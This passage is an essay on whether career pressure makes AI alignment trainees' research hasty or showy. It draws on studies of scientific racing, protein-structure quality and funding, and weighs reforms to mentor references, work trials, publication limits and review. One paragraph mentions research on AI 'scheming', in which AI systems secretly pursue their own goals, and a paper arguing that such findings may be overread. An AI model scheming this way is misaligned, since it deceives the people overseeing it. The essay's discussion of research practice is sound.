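Scientists may also hurry because someone else could publish the same finding first. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated a population of scientists who collected samples of different sizes before publishing. Larger samples made results more reliable but took longer to collect, which gave rivals more time to publish first. Each generation tended to copy the strategies of the most successful scientists in the previous one.

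When scientists received large rewards for being first, they moved toward smaller samples and less reliable research. Larger rewards for coming second reduced the problem. Making each study more expensive to start also helped, because it penalized scientists who ran many quick studies.

In the model Tiokhin discusses in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, larger rewards for negative results made research worse because scientists earned the same reward whether their study was large or tiny. Tiny studies often miss real effects, so they were an easy way to produce negative results. Crediting failed experiments is an obvious way to discourage alignment researchers from hiding them. But if evaluators gave that credit without checking the experiments, a trainee could earn it by running weak tests that were unlikely to find anything.

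One reviewer told the team that their main results seemed "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That's a reasonable criticism of all three models, which show how rewards could produce hasty work but not how often this happens.

Tiokhin's account is also a reason not to treat slow publication as proof of care. The paper took more than three years and appeared in a leading journal, but no reviewer checked the code, and the team hired someone to do it.

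*Bad Science Evolves*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, argues that poor methods can spread even among honest researchers. If institutions reward new, positive results over rigor, researchers whose habits produce such results do better, and those habits become more common. Something similar could happen in alignment if trainees who post quickly got more of the jobs and then mentored the next trainees.

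Some experimental evidence supports the effect of racing. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), participants gathered information before making a guess. Those who faced competition gathered less and guessed less accurately. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made people work harder, though they couldn't rule it out. A short game is very different from a research career, so evidence from working scientists is more useful.

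### What competition did in structural biology

Some of the best evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers can measure the quality of a result separately from its importance. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually from protein crystals. They deposit the structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with scores for how precise the data are and how well the structure fits the data.

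Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 16,215 protein structures from ordinary university and industry labs. They used facts a scientist would have known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other researchers would cite each structure. They called this prediction the structure's potential, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

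Teams were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to race each other to complete high-potential structures than low-potential ones. Scientists completed high-potential structures about two and a half months faster than low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years from data collection to deposit. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average high-potential structure was better than only about a quarter of low-potential ones.

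The quality gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to study well. It shrank by only 10% when Hill and Stein took the size of the structures into account. The gap was also similar when they compared projects run by the same lead scientist, so it doesn't seem to come from careless scientists choosing important proteins.

Hill and Stein then looked at 4,219 structures from structural genomics groups, large projects that aim to map many different proteins. People in these groups have less reason to race. Only 19% of their structures led to a published paper, compared with 83% for ordinary labs. The quality of the groups' structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. They attribute the extra drop in ordinary labs to competition. By this more cautious estimate, competition made scientists finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner and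 lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

Finally, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having early results for a project. They told some that a rival was unlikely and others that one was very likely. The first group expected to take 17 months to finish and submit a paper, and the second expected to take 11. Both groups also said which of six steps they would take before submitting, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code. A likely rival reduced this measure of care by only 3.4%, although the drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiments or running additional ones.

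Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and 8,237 people responded. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all. Most of the people contacted didn't reply, and those who did may have wanted to sound careful. Still, a rival cut the expected time by about a third and the planned checks by a few percent. Researchers seem to have ways to speed up besides cutting checks, such as putting other projects aside, so a trainee who works quickly before a deadline hasn't necessarily skipped them.

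Later deposits of the same proteins by other scientists closed about three quarters of the quality gap between ordinary labs' structures and those Hill and Stein would have expected without racing. But improving a structure usually meant starting again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein put the total cost of these improvements at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### What carries over to forum posts

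Trainees race against application deadlines as much as against each other, and missing a deadline may hurt them more than being scooped. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. A trainee who has no work to show when a lab closes its applications may have to wait a year to apply again.

Hill and Stein expect competition to reduce quality only where extra time would have improved the work. Extra time would help a trainee who needs another two weeks to repeat an experiment with different settings. It is less likely to help someone waiting for a good idea, who may be no closer to one in two months. Researchers also race to finish important projects only if they agree on which ones are important. Alignment researchers disagree about this a great deal, so a project's potential may have a weaker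 effect than it did for proteins.

How much harm a hasty result does depends on whether other people can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, a biologist who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If Sibley had rushed out half of it a year earlier, someone else could have added the remaining species without redoing any work. A rushed protein structure is much less useful to the next scientist, who has to grow another crystal.

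Other researchers can build on some incomplete alignment posts but may have to redo the work in others. If a trainee tests a method on one language model and says so, a reader can test it on more. If the trainee accidentally included the test answers in the training data, someone may have to redo the whole experiment. An author can correct a post the same day, whereas a scientist can't improve a crystal by editing a file. But editing a post helps only when the mistake is in the writing or the analysis.

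Comments also help some posts more than others. The post on SolidGoldMagikarp drew more than 200, while many other posts by MATS trainees got none. A mistake may therefore last only a few hours in a popular post but years in an obscure one. The obscure post misleads fewer people, but an employer may still find it through a link on the trainee's résumé.

In the protein data, the structural genomics groups, which had the least reason to race, shared their structures after an average of 0.6 years, compared with 1.7 years for everyone else. Most of these groups weren't waiting to finish a paper. Their structures also scored slightly better, though they tended to be smaller and simpler. This should worry critics of early posting, because it shows that work can be shared early without being done hastily. A trainee who posts clean data with a short description could be doing the same, and spending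 six months turning a weak experiment into a paper doesn't save other researchers any trouble.

### How fast do trainees work, and how carefully?

Nobody has measured whether trainees' early posts contain more mistakes than their later work. The closest evidence comes from surveys about how long projects took.

Ten weeks into the program, the MATS trainees who continued into the spring 2024 extension had felt far from publishable results. The NeurIPS deadline was about seven weeks later, and an interpretability workshop's deadline was a week after that. A trainee who started a project at the beginning of the main phase and submitted it to NeurIPS would therefore have had about 17 weeks of program time to run the experiments and write the paper.

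Despite the tight schedule, MATS saw conference deadlines as more of a help than a problem. Staff thought trainees concentrated too much on hands-on tasks and not enough on managing their projects, and that many would benefit from milestones tied to conferences. MATS also wanted to keep encouraging publications and legible work. So the organizers seem to have worried more about projects drifting than about trainees rushing.

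Trainees were evenly divided between falling short of their original goals, meeting them and exceeding them. This is little help in judging haste, since a trainee could meet a goal by cutting corners or miss it by checking everything twice. More usefully, trainees said they spent the main phase exploring ideas and the extension finishing experiments and turning them into papers, so a result posted in week ten would usually have missed that later work.

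In the survey of 72 early alumni, MATS asked how the program had affected their publications. It had sped one up by more than six months, according to 10%, and by one to six months, according to another 14%, while 8% said it had made the publication's quality "much higher". The speed and quality figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that MATS helped three times as many people work faster as work better. A one-month gain in speed is fairly modest, while "much higher" sounds like the top of the quality scale, and MATS didn't report how many people chose a smaller improvement. The groups are also small, with at most about 17 and six people.

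Trainees can finish sooner without rushing. For example, a mentor who tells a trainee to drop a hopeless idea saves time and improves the research. 78% of respondents thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have existed without MATS, which means many of them had no slower version to compare it with.

The alumni's comments are mixed. One praised MATS because a funded place with a good mentor eased the "maladaptive urgency" that is common among people entering the field. Another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Requirements that help evaluators judge trainees can evidently leave them less time for experiments. A third, a machine-learning engineer, thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder and the pace was slower.

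A late-2025 MATS survey gives a little evidence about what trainees produce later. Of the 43 respondents from older cohorts (4.0 to 6.1), 20 had a paper at a top conference, compared with 15 of the 63 from newer cohorts (7.0 to 8.1). If the newer group catches up, much of trainees' more polished work arrives a year or more after the program, and early posts don't stop them from producing it. But successful alumni are more likely to respond, especially years later, and conference acceptance is only a rough guide to quality.

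Transformer reports that academic researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability who don't engage with mainstream venues and tend to rediscover existing methods. A thorough literature review, one of the six checks in Hill and Stein's survey, is easy to skip when a decision is three weeks away. Trainees who came to AI from physics or software may also not know where to look. Nobody seems to have counted how often newcomers rediscover existing methods.

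Researchers could test for haste directly by rerunning the experiments in posts that include code and data and recording whether each post's main claim holds up. They could then compare posts from the weeks before an extension decision or a hiring deadline with other posts by trainees of the same mentors. If career pressure makes trainees careless, the main claims in posts from those weeks should fail to hold up more often.

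### Does the pressure change which problems people choose?

Some critics think the damage happens before a trainee runs any experiments. In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He compared this to the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

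Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check its answers directly. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy-related work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small but tangible results, so he feels that he is making progress and funders keep paying him. Bob has clearly produced something, but it is very hard to tell whether it matters. If this happens across the field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy things.

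Wentworth's complaint is different from the one about haste, because Bob's work might be slow, careful and honestly described. In the week 13 example, the trainee had already chosen a project and had to decide when to post. Under Wentworth's argument, a trainee who expects to need results by week 13 avoids hard problems from the start. Better checking wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with the experiment.

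Wentworth doesn't think funding explains everything. A third character, Carol, glimpses the hardest part of her problem, can't see how to begin, and turns back to something easier without quite noticing. Her friends treat the easier work as useful, which is enough to encourage her. She might do the same even with a guaranteed salary. Wentworth's main remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who are more likely to see a way to start.

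Many researchers objected in the comments on Wentworth's post. One thought that the example treated debate unfairly and that Wentworth was far too confident about what can't work. There is no proof that either approach must fail, and researchers can give up too soon at the first serious obstacle. On this view, Alice may have made the mistake, and Bob's small results may be how a hard problem eventually gets solved.

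Another commenter accused Wentworth of expecting perfection, and noted that language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow imitation that made no progress toward real understanding, a view that became harder to believe as the networks improved. Wentworth replied that plenty of bad work is normal, but that in alignment the worst work spreads most successfully. The commenter answered that popularity was a poor guide in AI research too, and the field advanced anyway. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale, though both turned out to be very important.

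Wentworth then conceded that interpretability research might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Many trainees work on interpretability, and much of it produces quick, visible results. So even Wentworth accepts that such work can add up to something important, given enough time.

Others agreed that valuable research may have nothing to show for years. One pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from an early idea to a theory. This makes it hard to decide whom to fund, since someone quietly making progress on a hard problem looks much like someone who is stuck. The person who raised this difficulty had no solution. A stranger reading Alice's application probably couldn't tell the difference, but a mentor who talks to her every week might, and could vouch for her even if she has no results.

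The same commenter thought early sharing was part of the answer. They said Einstein did much of this work alone and might have gone faster with more help, while LessWrong lets people discuss an idea long before they could publish it. Another reader added that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and Darwin at least 7,591, though it isn't clear how many were about science. People can evidently share half-formed thoughts for years while working slowly. But people don't list letters on job applications, and a letter goes to someone who knows the writer and can ask questions.

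Quick experiments also have a scientific justification. One commenter argued that theoretical work on the hardest problems lacks reliable feedback, so researchers can produce a lot of elegant mathematics with no practical use. They quoted Connor Leahy's view that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. New researchers especially may learn more from a small experiment that fails in a week than from a theory that nobody can test for three years.

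A physics PhD student in the same discussion wanted to work on alignment and saw MATS as the only obvious way in, but feared it would lead to the kind of research Wentworth criticizes. If many such people stay away, programs may lose applicants who would have taken on harder problems, though one comment isn't enough to tell how common this concern is.

LessWrong users returned to the post when they reviewed the best writing of 2024. One found its account of how researchers flinch from hard problems insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity. Another rated the post as harmful on balance, said it was wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees, and argued that much of what Wentworth criticizes is a sensible preference for solvable problems.

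Wentworth is probably right that visible results help people stay in the field, since a newcomer who produces nothing will struggle to get another grant. But this doesn't show that the results are worthless. Wentworth chose not to argue for that claim in the post and referred readers to earlier essays.

### Showy work

The evidence about haste can't settle whether career pressure makes research showier, because a trainee can spend six months checking a result and then oversell it, or post after a week and say plainly that it may be wrong. Hill and Stein's quality scores, for example, would be the same for a structure whether its authors described it modestly or called it a breakthrough.

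Trainees have a clear career reason to exaggerate. The recruiter who had less than five minutes per application was looking for something memorable, and a bold title is easier to remember than a careful one. Suppose overselling a result doubles the author's chance of an interview. If employers reject only the people they catch, overselling improves the author's chance of being hired unless interviewers see through it at least half the time. They may well do so in a field where people value honesty, but only if they read past the title before the interview.

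Social media can add to the temptation. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big machine-learning papers on Twitter before the conference. Researchers have less reason to go through peer review if their influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". Gleave was describing machine learning in general. A trainee's forum post may never reach Twitter, but upvotes on LessWrong could have a similar effect.

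Wentworth's own post shows how hard this is to judge. It was about researchers following the wrong rewards. The reviewer who considered it harmful called its title clickbait and guessed that it had earned its 328 points by being provocative. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, wrote a parody in which a researcher called John chooses "provocative dismissal" over careful engagement because it takes less work. Admirers would say that the post was popular because it was right, and the number of points can't show which explanation is correct.

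Researchers can also exaggerate for reasons unrelated to their careers. Transformer describes a paper comparing studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with research on ape language from about 50 years ago. The paper argues that most AI safety researchers are sincerely worried about powerful AI, and that this worry may lead them to read too much into signs of "rogue" behavior. It adds that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers claiming to find such behavior, which makes groupthink more likely. A trainee who shares these fears might overstate a result even with a secure job.

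No one has measured how showy trainees' posts are, or whether they become showier when a job is at stake. Upvotes and citations can't measure this. Hill and Stein point out that citations mix the quality of a project with the importance of its topic and the fame of its authors, and the same is surely true of upvotes. It would be better to give experienced researchers only a post's methods and data, ask how strong a conclusion these support, and compare their answers with the claims in the title and summary. The sample would have to include posts that hardly anyone read, because if showy posts are more likely to become well known, a sample of well-known posts would make trainees look showier than they are.

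## Which selection rules would reward careful work?

A trainee can take another month to check their work only if waiting won't lose them the job. Evaluators can make waiting safer by giving careful trainees another way to show ability before the hiring decision, or they can make a hasty post less useful to the trainee. Nobody seems to have tried either approach on some alignment trainees but not others and then compared their research. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, admission records and other sciences.

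### Mentor references

In the example of the trainee facing a hiring decision in week 13, the value of waiting was the chance that a mentor would vouch for them in time. A program could raise that chance by having every mentor write an evaluation before the trainee leaves. The employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested a structured evaluation covering research taste, execution speed, communication, independence and other qualities.

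A mentor can give credit for work that never appears in a post, such as a week the trainee spent proving that their own best result came from a bug. But the suggested list includes speed but not care, so a program that copied it unchanged might reward haste. The program should add a question about how the trainee tests their own claims.

References also tend to become inflated. Fortnow writes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that people in computer science usually write the most positive letter they can without lying, and readers have to infer their real opinion from it. This is harder now that many letters seem to be AI-generated. One reader commented that they would ignore any letter they could tell was AI-written, because they would assume the recommender didn't think much of the candidate.

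A program could counter inflation by telling employers how each mentor rated all their past trainees, so that a 9 from someone who always gives 9s would count for little. But MATS places about 120 trainees with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so many mentors would need years to build a useful record. Separate scores for different qualities may not help much either, given the halo effect in MATS's existing ratings. An employer would probably learn more from a specific account of the trainee dropping a promising result than from another score.

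The trainees most at risk are those who fall out with their mentor or whose mentor cares more about finishing a paper than getting it right. A second opinion, perhaps from the research manager, would give them some protection.

References also raise a more general fairness problem because they favor people who already have good mentors, while anyone can write a post. Of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, only 250 had a referee from an AI safety organization. If evaluators stopped reading public work and relied on people they knew, most of the other applicants would lose their best chance of getting noticed.

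This is a serious objection to using references for admission to a first program. It is weaker for trainees finishing a program, because they all have mentors, and requiring mentors to write evaluations would help trainees whose mentors would otherwise not get around to it. Posts are also less open to outsiders than they look, because experiments take unpaid time and sometimes a lot of computing. An open test would be fairer to outsiders than either a reference or a post, provided evaluators read the answers.

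### Longer observation and shorter trials

The organizations MATS interviewed wanted to watch candidates for longer than three months and in more realistic conditions. The extension already provides another 6 to 12 months. A mentor could use that time to step back, let the trainee choose the next experiment, and see how they do without close supervision.

An employer who has watched someone work for nine months has little reason to care when they posted their research. But other employers haven't seen that work, so the trainee would still need a reference or something public to show them. Long trials are also hard on people who can't spend a year on a stipend without a job guaranteed afterward, such as some parents and people who need a work visa.

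Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials that exist only to help employers choose whom to hire. They thought these trials would let organizations screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Only three such trials fit into a 12-week program, so the rest of the increase would have to come from taking more people at once. Each candidate might then get less supervision, and the employer would know less about them.

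Four weeks is also a short deadline, so candidates would have a strong reason to hurry. Unlike readers of a forum post, though, the employer can see what they skipped. A trial could therefore discourage careless work if the supervisor looked at the code and the failed runs, but it would probably make candidates hurry more if the supervisor saw only a final presentation.

Neel Nanda uses a similar selection process at MATS. In the round that opened in August 2025, about 32 people got a paid five-week online trial. They prepared part-time for three weeks, then did a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them for the main program, based largely on the sprint. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), the following round also included the five-week phase.

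The trial seems to give people with a limited record a real chance. In one earlier cohort, five of Nanda's eight trainees had little previous experience in interpretability. People who weren't selected also benefited. Five found other mentors in that cohort, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Nanda admits that some participants find the competition very stressful. Most events took place in the early evening in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia, and people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time.

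It isn't clear that this method picks better researchers than the usual one. MATS left Nanda's group out of its mentor-by-mentor analyses because selection for that group runs separately.

### Tasks that reward doubt

Nanda's application task gives credit for evidence both for and against the applicant's own hypothesis. In the 2025 instructions, he also told applicants not to rush the write-up and allowed them up to two hours beyond the time limit to write a summary. Applicants could submit existing research, but Nanda held it to a higher standard than work done for the application. This makes an earlier post less valuable to applicants, because a mediocre one would count for less than 12 good hours on a new problem.

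Applicants can learn to sound doubtful, so a better test would make them put a number on their doubt. Suppose each applicant states a probability p that their main result will hold up when the evaluator reruns the experiment on a second model. The applicant then receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the result holds and p² if it fails.

An applicant who thinks the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if they say so. Claiming 95% raises the expected penalty to about 0.36, and saying 50% to seem modest raises it slightly, to 0.25. Under this rule, applicants always get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

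An applicant could still do well by choosing a dull claim that is almost certain to be true. The evaluator would have to judge separately whether the question was interesting, or give everyone the same set of claims. Rerunning experiments also takes time, though AI coding agents have made it much easier. No alignment program appears to score applicants this way, so this is only a sketch of a possible task.

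MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers a test of research judgment used in the summer 2026 applications. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, using a scenario about nanobots. Of the 791 empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors' stage, 393 took the test.

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Share that at least one mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
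| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64 | 12% |

The test scored 0.63 at predicting whether a mentor would rank someone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The main application score reached 0.62 for the same people. MATS concluded that the test didn't add a dramatic amount. But the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they measured different things. If both roughly follow bell curves, combining them would raise the predictive score to about 0.68, a worthwhile gain for one exercise.

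The result is weaker evidence about research judgment than it seems. Mentors apparently knew applicants' scores, since according to the analysis they looked past high ones where there was evidence of AI misuse. Some of the link may therefore come from mentors trusting the test. The analysis also covers only rankings, invitations and offers, not whether people with high scores went on to do better research. And the applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged the same score as the best honest group, so the usefulness of a take-home version depends on how well the program can detect misuse.

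### Limits on quantity

Theoretical computer scientists have a similar problem with too many quick results, because AI now makes it much easier to prove theorems and write them up. Fortnow reported in November 2026 that a group of theory faculty had asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate. They also wanted committees to test how well candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk.

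Similar limits already exist in Europe. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts cites the German and Dutch research funders, which judge applicants on the few publications they may attach, and the European Research Council, which allows up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Under a three-paper rule, a new paper helps its author only if it is better than their third best. Huiberts argues that this removes the reward for posting weak AI-generated work just to claim a result first. Huiberts has found stable employment while publishing about one paper a year, so it is possible to publish slowly and have a career under these rules, but this one example doesn't show how common that is.

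The argument doesn't apply well to trainees, because most of them don't have three good pieces of work. A trainee with one post and two empty slots can still gain from a hasty second post. A limit of one would do more to improve quality, but only if someone reads the paper. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates for faculty jobs uploaded a single paper, but Fortnow wasn't sure that someone always read it.

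Limits on submissions also don't show evaluators the work that candidates leave out. Suppose a trainee tries 20 ideas, all of them wrong, and each has a 5% chance of looking right by accident. The chance that at least one looks right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the trainee will submit an idea that looks right. An evaluator could ask for a short list of everything else the trainee tried on the project. Trainees could lie, but a mentor would often know.

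The theory faculty's version would disadvantage newcomers. It lets candidates include any number of works from before July 2026, so an established researcher can still list many, while someone who started that autumn can list only three. Limits on the number of works may also hurt people who make small but useful contributions to many projects.

A limit can change what trainees write only if they hear about it first. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urged mathematics departments to state in the current year's job listings which activities they will reward. Alignment employers could do the same in a sentence, for instance by saying that they will read one piece of work, public or not.

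### What STOC is trying

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is running a larger experiment for its 2027 meeting, limiting each author to five papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the committee wanted to keep the number of submissions low enough for meaningful discussion. The two previous meetings drew about 800 each, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665 for STOC. There might have been even more without the limit, but it clearly didn't prevent a large increase, since it doesn't restrict the number of authors.

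Authors must also put their names on submissions and make them public. The committee hopes this will stop people from submitting unfinished drafts to meet the deadline. Alignment trainees give some reason to doubt this, because their forum posts are already public, usually under their own names, and many are unfinished. Publicity may work better in a field where everyone expects submissions to be complete.

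STOC's video requirement is probably the one most useful to alignment evaluators. STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020 (Huiberts, 2026, *The STOC Video*), but the earlier ones were for people who wanted to watch the talks. For 2027, a human author must appear on camera for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the paper's main ideas and difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors can't use the video to correct a mistake or supply a missing proof.

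A trainee who knows they will have to explain a result has more reason to understand it before posting. Making a video would take a moderate amount of time. Huiberts spends half a week on a polished one, but STOC doesn't require polish. An employer with 800 applicants couldn't watch every video, but watching 25 minutes from each of 20 finalists would take about eight hours. A trainee could still rehearse an AI-written script. A short live interview would be harder to fake because the interviewer could ask questions.

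Videos could hurt good researchers who are nervous on camera or less fluent in English, though STOC lets authors ask for an exception to any of its rules. STOC won't announce its acceptance decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the accepted papers are better.

### Longer funding

The best evidence for any of these proposals comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that tolerates early failure, with scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI chose people instead of projects, funded them for five years at a time and was fairly lenient at the first review. Scientists who weren't renewed still got about two years of reduced support. NIH grants typically lasted three to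 five years, paid for a particular project and ended if the renewal failed.

HHMI doesn't pick scientists at random, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues used a control group of scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the two groups to look alike before the HHMI appointments, then compared how each group's output changed afterward.

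HHMI support raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This makes it less likely that HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well, since such people should have had fewer failures. The scientists seem instead to have taken bigger risks. As Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

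The study can't separate the effect of HHMI's patience from that of its money and prestige, both of which could bring more citations. It also concerns accomplished scientists with their own laboratories, who had already shown that they could use freedom well. And it measures how bold and influential research is, not how careful. A scientist with five years has time to repeat an experiment, but the citation counts don't show whether they did.

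An extension of 6 to 12 months can't copy the five years. A trainee who has six months and starts applying for jobs halfway through has about three months without much pressure. But MATS could easily copy some of the other terms. It could tell trainees by week six that they will get the extension unless their mentor objects. MATS already accepts roughly 80% of applicants for the extension, so this would change few decisions, and it would remove most of the remaining reason to produce something impressive by week ten. MATS could also let trainees abandon a failing project without losing their place.

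A version of HHMI's wind-down would help with the job search. Trainees who finish without a position would get two more months of stipend, which comes to $15,360 each at the current rate. They could then spend the last part of the extension checking a result instead of rushing to post it before the money runs out.

All of this would use money that could support new trainees. The money that funds one person for twelve months could fund two people for six, so some applicants would miss out on a place. Failure-tolerant funding also requires someone who can tell a good attempt that failed from a year of unfocused work. For a trainee, that would have to be the mentor, which is another reason to improve mentor evaluations first.

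### Checking work after it appears

Trainees would also have more reason to be careful if mistakes in published posts were exposed more often. Conference review can't easily expose mistakes in unfinished work, and reviewers have less and less time. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, according to STOC.

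A group of researchers is setting up the Alignment Journal to fill some of the gap between forum posts and conferences. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Each accepted paper would come with a short guide in which the reviewers explain who should read it, what it contributes and what its caveats are. The editors hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission, though they expect to be slower at first.

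The reviewers' guide could be very useful to a hiring team with five minutes per candidate, because an expert would already have identified the weak points. It would also reward trainees for doing the checks that experts look for. A month is short enough that some trainees might get a decision during an extension.

But many trainees won't benefit soon. The journal is starting with foundational and theoretical research, and will consider experiments that inform it. Most of MATS's places are for empirical work. The journal doesn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments. A reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental setup, before anyone knew the results. Such a rule would remove much of the reward for exaggerating findings. One of the editors thought this rule was probably a low priority, because foundational research should suffer less from a bias toward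 striking results.

The founders acknowledge that the journal could become a bottleneck where people compete for status. Another reader proposed that authors pay a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers rejected the paper as junk. That might deter careless submissions, but it would deter trainees with little money the most.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that if weak posts ever crowd LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, the sites could tighten moderation or change how much karma, the score from readers' votes, affects a post's visibility. A critic replied that people who feel unfairly shut out may start working against the filter, and compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd hadn't felt much such pressure from applicants MATS rejected, but acknowledged that it might come later.

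Giving karma more influence could easily backfire. Readers vote for posts they find interesting or agree with, so a bold claim may rank above a careful negative result. Newcomers would find it even harder to get comments that might catch their mistakes. Stricter moderation has a better chance of removing careless work, though moderators would need time and expertise to judge experiments as well as prose. Neither change would do much about posts written for job applications, because an applicant can still link to a post that hardly anyone on the forum has seen.
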